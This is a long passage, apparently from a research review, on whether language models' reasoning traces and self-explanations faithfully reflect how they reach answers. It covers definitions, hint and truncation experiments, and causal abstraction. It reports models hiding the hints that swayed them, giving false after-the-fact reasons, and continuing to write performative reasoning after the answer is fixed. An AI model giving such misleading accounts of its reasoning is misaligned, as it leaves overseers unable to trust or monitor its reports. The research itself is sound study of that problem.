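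The three requirements that remain after dropping validity don't ensure that the trace is true. In the notepad with 11, 13 and 16, every number affects the output, the output depends on them, and no total is missing. But the numbers are not the real totals, so the notepad is not sound in the sense used for other explanations. Requiring this soundness fits Barez and colleagues' own short definition, under which a faithful explanation identifies the important causes and correctly describes how they are related.

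Only some claims require causal relevance and dependence. The notepad that the program never reads is correct if we take it to mean "the program went through these totals", but wrong if we take it to mean "the program got its output from these written numbers". People usually read a trace in the second, stronger sense because it comes before the answer and often ends with "so the answer is".

### Faithfulness as information flow

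Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by the route that information takes. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer reaches it through the trace:

$$P \to C \to A$$

The error is a shortcut from $P$ directly to $A$. For example, a hint might change the answer while the trace stays almost the same as without the hint. Jia and colleagues require three properties:

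- **Sufficiency.** The trace nearly determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness.** For someone who has the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity.** Changing the trace changes the answer.

This completeness is different from the kind that Barez and colleagues require. In the planet example, deleting the professor's line while keeping the trace about Jupiter's size lowered the probability of B only from 0.97 to 0.95, so almost all of the hint's effect had gone through the trace. The trace is still seriously incomplete as a report, because it leaves out the professor. The copied "32 cm" is similar, because the hint's number reaches the answer through the trace but its source doesn't appear there.

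Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent, but sufficiency and completeness are connected:

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \le H(A \mid C)$$

If the trace leaves almost no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt can't reduce it much further. Any trace that ends by naming the answer is therefore both sufficient and complete if the model reliably gives the answer it has named. Even the one-line trace "The answer is B" would have all three properties if the model changed its answer whenever someone changed the letter, although a reader can't learn from that trace why the model chose B.

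The account is more useful for finding shortcuts that bypass a trace. Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models, one of which more often acknowledged when a hint had changed its answer. A measure of sufficiency and two measures based on gradients ranked the models in the expected order. But a measure of necessity, which compares the answers with and without access to the trace, ranked them in the reverse order.

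They also changed how models learn, for instance by letting only the trace positions contribute directly to weight updates. On arithmetic questions with hints, this made the hint's number appear in the trace more often, but that measure also counts traces that copied "32 cm" without mentioning the hint. Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the models trained on mathematics problems without hints and the researchers added wrong hints only in the test. With ordinary training, models that followed a hint acknowledged it less and less often, while with the changed training the rate stayed stable. Closing the shortcut may therefore encourage models to disclose their reasons, even though the definition doesn't require them to.

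### The trace as an external working state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to treat the trace as a message. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory is wiped every ten seconds, and in each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever helps with the next interval's work, perhaps in private abbreviations, and an outsider could easily misread it.

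The whiteboard corresponds to the text, which is the only thing that carries information from one run of the model to the next. The text is a state in the computer science sense, meaning it holds what the computation needs to continue. It doesn't have to record how the computation reached that state, and many different computations could have produced the same text.

Levy and colleagues use this view to reject readers' assumptions that the trace contains all the reasoning and that its words mean the same to the model as to people. They illustrate both with programs that compute the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One program writes down only some of the numbers and recomputes the missing ones when it needs them. Another adds 10 to every number it writes, as in the notepad example. Even the ordinary list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 doesn't explain how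 a program computed 42, although the program needed all five numbers.

These examples show only that a useful trace could be incomplete or in code, not that actual models' traces are. Levy and colleagues state as a general fact that traces are not faithful explanations, but the evidence they cite supports the weaker claim that traces often leave out important causes and that models sometimes don't use what they have written. They also concede that training on large amounts of ordinary language may make models more likely to use words in their usual sense. In that case, "the longest side is 13 cm" could both carry a result to the next step and truthfully tell a reader what it is.

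A reasoning trace's two roles, describing the computation and carrying it forward, can compete. The text needs room for both, and the most efficient state for carrying the computation forward might be unreadable. Barez and colleagues discuss a more optimistic view, that the trace in a hard task is the computation in readable form. They reply that a model may rely on its trace for one task but not for another, so researchers have to judge the trace's faithfulness task by task.

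The table applies the three approaches to variants of the triangle trace. The first column of verdicts holds if people read the trace as a report of how the model reached its answer.

| Trace | As a report | As information flow | As a working state |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies 32 from the hint without mentioning it | wrong, because it omits the hint | no error if the hint acts only through the copied line | no error, because it carries the 32 forward |
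| gives 17 for the longest side, as the model really calculated | correct | no error | no error in carrying the result, though the answer is wrong |
| writes every length 10 cm too high, and the model subtracts 10 on reading | wrong, because the stated lengths are false | insufficient for an outside reader who doesn't know the code | no error |
| gives a valid calculation that the model ignores | wrong about where the answer came from | fails necessity | plays no part in the computation |

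A reasoning trace viewed as a working state can fail only by not carrying the information that later steps need. If someone misreads it, the mistake is the reader's. This view is a useful warning but a poor standard for explanations, because it doesn't allow a trace to be false.

### Explanations written after the answer

Some evidence about traces actually concerns self-explanations. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They found two parallel paths inside the model. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95.

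When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This partly resembles what they found, since one path did combine the 6 and the 9, but they found nothing that corresponded to carrying a 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process.

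Barez and colleagues include this case among traces that omit a shortcut, and describe such traces as "lossy, not false". Neither label fits. Because the model wrote the description after the answer, tests of causal relevance and dependence don't apply to it. It can only be true or false as a report, and the part about carrying appears to be false. (The method that Lindsey and colleagues used doesn't reveal everything in the model, so a hidden carrying step remains possible.)

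The same words could have been correct as a reasoning trace. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used that 1 when adding the tens. Researchers could have tested this by changing the 1 to a 2 and checking whether the answer rose to 105, but they can't test the self-explanation this way because it came after the answer.

### The summaries that developers show to users

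Most people who use a commercial model never see its trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that the visible text is always a summary written by a different model. The model that does the reasoning never receives this summary, and on newer models the developer has to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the raw trace also stays hidden there, with a summary available on request. OpenAI's open-weight models, which people can run themselves, are an exception, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers how to return their raw traces.

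Such a summary is correct about the model's processing only if the summary matches the trace and the trace matches the processing. Anthropic's assurance that summarising preserves the key ideas of the thinking is about the first condition. Google's *Gemini thinking* goes further and tells developers that they can see from the summaries "how it broke down the task and arrived at its conclusion", which is true only if the trace also matches the processing.

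The planet prompt shows that a summary can match a trace without explaining the model's answer. A summary of the trace about Jupiter's size might say, "The model compared the planets by size and chose Jupiter as the largest." This matches the trace exactly, but the model rarely answers B without the professor's line. The summary therefore omits the main cause of the model's tendency to answer B, and a more careful summary of the same trace would omit it too.

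A summary can also mislead when the trace is faithful. If the trace read "A professor thinks it is B, so I'll go with B" and this was the real reason for the answer, a summary that mentioned only the size of the planets would leave that reason out. A summary that is false about the trace can also name the real cause by chance. This would happen if the professor's opinion was the real cause and the trace omitted it, but the summarising model wrongly added that the trace relied on a professor's opinion.

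OpenAI's guide contains a sample summary of a reasoning trace for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is just "The capital of France is Paris." Even if the summary matches the trace perfectly, it doesn't show how the model arrived at "Paris", which it could probably have produced without any trace.

Users of these hosted models can't check the summary against the raw trace, because they can't see the trace. They also can't test the summary by editing it, because the reasoning model doesn't take it as input. They can still delete the professor's line, run the prompt another hundred times and count how often the model answers B, since that test requires only the answers.

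## Experiments on the faithfulness of reasoning traces

Researchers test reasoning traces by changing the prompt, changing the trace, checking its logic, or using it to predict the model's answers to other questions. Some results suggest that traces are nearly worthless as explanations, while others suggest that they are quite informative, partly because the experiments test different claims.

### Hints in the prompt

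Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards particular answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, for example by making A the right answer to every sample question in the prompt. The models chose the suggested answers more often, but their traces gave other reasons without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave hints to models trained to write long traces and examined cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

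The two prompts differ only in the hint, so researchers can attribute a changed answer to the hint if they rule out chance. In the planet example, 10 of 100 runs end in B without the hint, so about 10 of the 70 that end in B with it would probably have done so anyway. The hint may not have influenced those runs, in which case their traces omit nothing by not mentioning it.

Researchers also have to decide whether a trace mentions the hint, which can be hard. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) cites a study by Young in which a keyword search and a language model gave rates of 74.4 and 69.7 percent on the same data. The choice of method was enough to reverse rankings.

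### Traces that carry a hint without mentioning it

Zaman and Srivastava reproduced the main result with three small open models and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, a suggested answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking answers. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80 percent of the traces for changed answers did not mention the hint. With the metadata and black-square hints, nearly all of these traces omitted it.

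One objection to calling a trace unfaithful for omitting the hint is that a trace is a short text about a computation spread over an enormous number of operations, so it has to leave things out. Such a trace may still be accurate about the rest, which would make it incomplete but not unsound.

To support this, they applied two other tests to the traces that had failed the hint test. In the filler test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20 percent of the traces passed in many settings, and 60 percent passed for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares hint. In the unlearning test, they trained the model to forget the content of one step and checked whether its answer without a trace changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained such a step, whatever the dataset or hint. Gemma-3-4B did better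 on the filler test and worse on the unlearning test.

Passing either test shows that the trace, or the knowledge in it, affects the answer, but not that the trace gives the reason the answer changed.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a hint goes unmentioned only because researchers look at a single trace. For each question they drew 128 traces and kept the $n$ that led to the hinted answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions it is

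$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose with the metadata or the squares. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's hint is really incompleteness.

The numbers only weakly support that conclusion. If each trace has a 0.13 probability of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 mentions it is $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, whatever the reason the others omit it. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random variation would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But if one trace in a thousand mentions the squares, the probability of at least one mention is still below 0.02 at $k = 16$, so different starting rates could explain the different curves. A user also normally reads one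 trace, not 16.

The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. Drawing 16 traces gives it 16 chances to report a mention that isn't there. The filler and unlearning results are more reliable, because Zaman and Srivastava repeated those tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

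Their best evidence separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let $x$ be the prompt without the hint and $x_h$ the prompt with it. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect comes from swapping in the new trace without adding the hint:

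$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

Suppose that without the hint, the model writes a trace in favour of Venus and then gives B a probability of 0.02. Adding the professor's line to the prompt while keeping this trace raises the probability to 0.05, a direct effect of 0.03. Leaving the professor's line out but replacing the trace with the one about Jupiter's size raises it to 0.95, an indirect effect of 0.93, so the hint affects the answer almost entirely through a trace that never mentions it.

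Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects for traces that omit the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, and often about as large as the direct effect. The larger effect was usually the direct one when the metadata gave the answer away and the indirect one when the hint was the subtler pattern of squares. Larger models also showed indirect effects in several settings. But for Qwen3-32B with metadata, the indirect effect was negative, so the trace written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely.

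So these traces help determine the answer, rather than being added after the hint has fixed it. But someone who wants to know whether the model defers to professors could read a hundred of them and still reach the wrong conclusion.

A result from Du and colleagues seems to conflict with the indirect effects. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about moral disputes, with or without a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. The cue raised the model's agreement with the suggestion from 37 to 95 percent. Without the cue, 58 percent of the traces had at least one step that changed the probability of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 15 percent with the cue.

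The cue had usually determined the answer before the trace began. But Du and colleagues let the model continue freely from each point, so the cue could still have influenced the answer through the trace. If the model would write some argument for the hinted answer in any case, no single step changes the odds of that answer, even though the answer may well depend on the argument.

### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

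Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the trace instead of the prompt. They cut it short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, paraphrased it, or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text. They found that models' final answers sometimes didn't depend on their traces.

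More recent experiments truncate reasoning traces to find when the answer becomes fixed. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped the trace after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32 percent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. On multiple-choice questions, about half of the traces never changed the answer the model gave without reasoning.

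For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable option, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model was already confident before it reasoned. Suppose a model initially gives Venus a probability of 0.30 and each other planet slightly less, and the trace then raises Venus to 0.99. The recorded answer is Venus both times.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by tracking the model's confidence. The study tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. It excluded traces the model didn't need, meaning those where it was already right without reasoning or gained less than 0.5 in confidence.

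In the traces that remained, confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68 percent of the trace for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, and after 13 to 23 percent for Gemma-4-26B. Before the boundary, the model often favoured one or more other answers and then abandoned them, so it seems to really change its answer in that part of the trace.

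They then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition problems by adding or subtracting up to 5. In one condition, they changed numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the trace. In the other, they changed only the numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
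| 20 percent | 61 percent | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 27 percent | 72 percent |

Scalena and colleagues found that the model gives the same answer when the text after the boundary is removed. But when they changed half of the numbers in that text, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs. Their description of the text as having little to no impact on the answer therefore holds for removing it but not for altering it. The final sentences probably restate the answer, and a wrong number there could lead the model to a different one.

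In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in activations. At each step, they converted the activations of nine open models into token probabilities, as if the computation had already reached the last layer. A step counts as aligned if the correct answer has a probability above 0.3 and the trace has already stated it, or if neither is true. On average, 61.9 percent of steps were aligned. In 58.0 percent of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, the probability had stopped changing while the trace continued.

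Li and colleagues call these "confabulated" steps, but their definition doesn't require the text to be false. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that most of it doesn't contribute to the answer. They also found that alignment tended to be lowest where reasoning improved accuracy most. However, one planning benchmark accounted for much of that correlation, which was not significant when they used ranks.

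Their measure concerns only timing. Suppose a trace works through a proof and states the answer in its last line, but the model has favoured that answer since the second line. Nearly every step counts as misaligned, even if each sentence accurately describes something the model computed. After the boundary, though, gpt-oss-20b often writes as if it were rechecking its answer. A reader will take this to mean that the outcome is still open, and the experiments show that it usually isn't.

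### Text that researchers put into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted their own sentences into a model's reasoning traces. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, one item appeared in over 99 percent of ordinary answers, like Einstein in the list of scientists. The inserted text gave either a plausible reason to leave that item out (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name) or an extreme one (the model hates humans). They then asked the model why the item was missing and counted how often its reply acknowledged the inserted reason.

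| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still include the item | Replies that acknowledge the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. We know these replies are wrong about the cause, because without the inserted text Einstein is almost always on the list.

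The last column understates the acknowledgement rate of some models because Hao and colleagues report follow-up replies for all 30,000 edited traces, even when the list still contained the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6 percent of the plausible cases, so its acknowledgement rate among the lists that did change could be as high as $35.3/56.4$, or 63 percent. For extreme reasons, the same correction raises its rate only to 7 percent. The gap between plausible and extreme reasons may partly reflect training not to repeat offensive text.

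These replies are self-explanations, so the experiment counts against self-explanations rather than traces. The edited trace contained the real reason for Einstein's absence, but the reply to the follow-up question was misleading.

### Valid derivations and important steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a correct answer is a sign that the reasoning before it is sound, as people often assume. It used synthetic word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on, so the program can check each step of a trace. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ and 21 salivary glands, and each marsh contains 21 manatees. To count a manatee's organs, a trace should add 18 and the number of salivary glands. If it adds the number of manatees per marsh instead, the total is still 39, but the derivation is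 invalid.

Small models with 124 million parameters were trained on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations and tested on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

On the hardest problems, just over half of these invalid traces contained no error in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem. Some of the correct answers may be luck, because the arithmetic in these problems has only 23 possible values, and a program that always answers zero would be right about 15 percent of the time.

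Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on traces from other problems answered 82 percent of problems within the training range correctly, although every trace it wrote was about something else. A model trained to answer without any trace reached 88 percent, so the mismatched traces didn't help. Scrambled traces were more useful. A model trained on traces whose first 30 percent of sentences were jumbled wrote no valid derivations, but it solved 75 percent of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25 percent for the model without traces.

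The study measures validity rather than faithfulness, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to large commercial models. Still, the rise from 0.5 to 31.6 percent is a good reason not to assume that traces reliable on familiar problems stay reliable on harder ones.

Consequential steps are also hard to find, partly because they are rare. When Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems without its long-reasoning mode, only about 2 percent of the steps were consequential.

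Measurement error limits the score that even a perfect judge could get. The best language model judging from the text reached only about a ninth of this maximum on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Models trained specifically for the task reached roughly half the maximum for traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 percent for most traces that ended in a right one. Traces with wrong answers may be easier to judge because the decisive step is often the line that states the answer.

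A step with no measured importance can still be logically necessary. If a model would always work out a subtotal, or reliably recover from getting it wrong, then writing the subtotal doesn't change the odds of the final answer. A judge can reasonably mark that step as important, but is then assessing its logical role rather than its effect on the answer.

### Predicting the model's other answers

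Hint tests become less informative as models stop following crude hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and quotes Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The paper instead proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

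A model first judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then sees a similar patient who differs in at most two features, and predicts the first model's answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and $a_1$ its accuracy with them, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

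$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An observer who improves from 70 to 78 percent gets a gain of $0.08/0.30$, or 27 percent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The gain was positive for every model and ranged from 11 to 37 percent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. They reached the same conclusion when they gave the observers reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but commercial models showed no clear trend.

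Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The principle therefore did not describe how the model generally decides such cases.

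To test whether another model could have explained the answers just as well, Mayne and colleagues showed the observers explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These explanations helped the observers less, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that a model tends to write down the considerations it usually applies and then applies them again to the next patient. Its explanation would then help the observer even if it did not draw on the computation behind the first answer.

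The experiment is good evidence for claims about a model's behaviour. If an explanation cites the patient's age, and knowing this helps observers predict the model's answers for older and younger patients, the explanation carries true information about what the model responds to. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the model's internal steps, because different steps can lead to the same answers. The tests also covered only yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, so they don't show how well explanations predict what a model does in a long task.

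### Why the tests disagree

The main tests differ in what a trace has to do to pass and in which cases they cover.

| Test | A trace passes if | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | it mentions the hint | answers that the hint changed |
| Filler | the answer changes when dots replace the trace | any trace |
| Inserted mistake | the answer changes | any trace |
| Paraphrase | the answer stays the same | any trace |
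| Unlearning | the answer without a trace changes after the model forgets a step | answers that are the same with and without the trace |
| Prediction | it helps an observer predict related answers | questions with close variants |

An accurate trace for an easy question may help an observer predict the model's other answers, but it fails the filler test because the model can answer without it.

If the tests all measured one property imperfectly, training a model to do better on one test should usually improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions. They sampled several traces for each question, scored them with one test, and trained the model to produce traces like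 the highest-scoring ones.

Training on a test that changes the trace (truncation, inserted mistakes, paraphrase or filler) improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning score improved the other scores in 24 of 30 cases on one set of questions and 23 of 25 on the other. Transfer among the four tests that change the trace was weaker. Training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the first set and 51 of 72 on the second, where chance would give 36 in each.

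The size of the improvement also varied. On the first set of questions, training on the filler test improved the unlearning score about 83 percent as much as training on that score directly, while training on inserted mistakes improved it only about a fifth as much. The tests therefore overlap, but not enough for one to replace another. Improvement on several tests also doesn't prove that a trace is more faithful, because training that makes a model depend more on its trace will raise several scores whether or not the trace has become a more accurate report.

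Disagreement can also arise because researchers select different traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces when the model already answered correctly without them. The unlearning test covers only answers that the model also gives without a trace. Even with the same model and questions, the two methods would cover almost entirely different traces.

Some studies include only correct answers, and Pan and Pan worked out what this does to the result. Let $C$ be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let $A$ be 1 if its answer changes as it should after an intervention. The difference between the score for correct answers and the score for all answers is

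$$\Delta = P(A=1 \mid C=1) - P(A=1) = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The score for all problems matches the score for correctly solved problems only if the model responds properly to the intervention equally often in solved and unsolved cases. In August 2026, Pan and Pan tested this on 1,000 arithmetic problems with Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, which answered 51.5 percent of them correctly. After a change to one intermediate value, its answer was right in 58.1 percent of the cases where it had solved the original problem and in about 43 percent of the others. The score for all problems was 50.7 percent, so counting only the solved ones would have raised it by 7.4 percentage points. Three other models also showed positive differences, of 1.6 to 6.0 points, but only the largest of these was statistically significant.

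Pan and Pan changed the problem and presented it as a new one, without editing the model's own trace. Their $A$ therefore records whether the model solved a second, closely related problem, and as expected, a model that solved the first did better on the second. The formula holds for any intervention, but the 7.4 points can't be used to correct published scores on traces. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace when researchers know how the answer should change, and otherwise stating which traces the score leaves out.

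## Causal abstraction as a single standard

Causal abstraction is a proposal to put tests based on interventions, such as deleting a line of the prompt, editing a trace or changing an activation, into one form. These tests measure different things and often give conflicting results. Under the proposal, a researcher writes the explanation as a small causal model, makes matching interventions on that model and on the network, and checks whether the two respond alike. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as a foundation for all of mechanistic interpretability, and Barez and colleagues use it to define faithful traces. If it worked for every kind of explanation, researchers could use a single rule to judge whether attributions, summaries and traces are correct.

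### When a small model matches a network

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. A neural network has this form, since each unit computes its value from the values in earlier layers. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual.

To compare a network $\mathcal{L}$ with a small model $\mathcal{H}$, a researcher needs an alignment between them. The alignment assigns to each variable $X$ of the small model a group of units $\Pi_X$ in the network and a map $\pi_X$, which translates the numbers in that group into a value of $X$. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none. Together the maps give a translation $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the small model, and a translation $\omega$ from interventions on groups of units to interventions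 on variables. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under the intervention, and Run gives the final values of all variables. Intervening on the network and translating the outcome therefore gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the small model. A translation that mixed all the units together could also satisfy the equation. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, exact agreement alone doesn't show where in the network each variable is. The groups of units supply that information.

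### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone explains that it first computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$. As a causal model, the explanation has an intermediate variable $s = a + b$ and an output $y = s + c$. The alignment specifies which units are supposed to hold $s$.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which takes values from one run and inserts them into another. The researcher runs the network on $(4, 5, 6)$ and records the activations of the named units, which should represent $4 + 5 = 9$. The researcher then runs the network on $(1, 2, 3)$, which normally gives 6, but replaces those units' activations with the recorded ones. If the explanation is correct, the network should now output $9 + 3 = 12$.

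Any other output refutes the explanation for these units, although other units might still hold $a + b$. The output also gives some evidence of what these units hold instead.

| What the units carry | Output with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output with values from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ alone | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ alone | 9 | 10 |
| $c$ alone | 9 | 12 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 13 |
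| $a + c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 19 |

Units that carry $a + c$ or $b + c$ would also produce an output of 12, so that output is not enough to confirm the explanation. Values from $(4, 6, 9)$ make a better test because they give a different output in every row.

Researchers repeat the intervention for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of the $N$ interventions after which the network and the small model give the same output:

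$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[y_{\mathcal{L}}^{(k)} = y_{\mathcal{H}}^{(k)}\big]$$

If the outputs match for 940 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 0.94, but some matches occur by chance. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, the outputs still match in about 7 percent of pairs for units that have no effect on the output, because $a + b$ happens to be the same in both runs. With yes-or-no answers, about half the pairs can match by chance.

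Geiger and colleagues treat such scores as degrees of faithfulness and don't prescribe one measure. For safety reasons, people may need a perfect match on some inputs and care less about others. They give an example of a perfect match, a network built by hand for a task whose input is four shapes in two pairs. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The explanation is that the network checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With 81 possible inputs, there are 531,441 ways to run the network on one input while replacing the results of the two checks with results from other runs. The network and the explanation give the same answer in every case.

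In a trained network, a single unit rarely represents a whole variable. Distributed alignment search therefore rotates a layer's activations so that a variable can correspond to a direction across many units. It trains the rotation to make the network's outputs match those the explanation predicts, so it favours any alignment that makes the explanation succeed, whatever the reason.

### Other explanations in the same form

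The average error $L_\mu(e)$ from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes this score as a special case. If the questions are equally likely interchange interventions, and an answer counts as an error when the outputs differ, the accuracy is $1 - L_\mu(e)$. Other methods use different questions, error measures and sets of allowed explanations.

The framework treats attributions as models that add up one contribution per input. It doesn't include written summaries or reasoning traces, but they can take the same form once someone identifies their variables. The table does this for examples from earlier sections.

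| Explanation | Small causal model | Question | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor's line has a deletion score of 0.60. | line → frequency of B | How often does the model answer B without the line? | difference between predicted and actual frequency |
| The lender refuses incomes below 20,000. | income → decision | What does the lender's model decide if the income changes? | share of decisions that differ |
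| An activation's summary mentions a professor who endorses B and predicts the answer B. | endorsement in the activation → answer | How often does the model answer B if someone removes the endorsement from the activation? | difference between predicted and actual frequency |
| A trace gives the longest side as 13 and the perimeter as 30. | two short sides → longest side → perimeter | What does the model answer if 13 becomes 14? | whether the answer differs from 31 |

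The deletion score and the income rule have no variable between input and output. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about LIME, whose fidelity measure needs only a two-variable model. Such a model has no intermediate steps, so it can't meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement for matching steps.

Integrated gradients come closer, because researchers can apply them to units inside the network. If the baseline consists of activations from another run, efficiency guarantees that the scores add up to the effect of inserting those activations, which is the result of an interchange intervention. Running the network once to get this total takes much less computation than computing the integrals. The individual scores still don't show the effect of inserting only one of the activations.

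### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations of AI models have a similar problem. Attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

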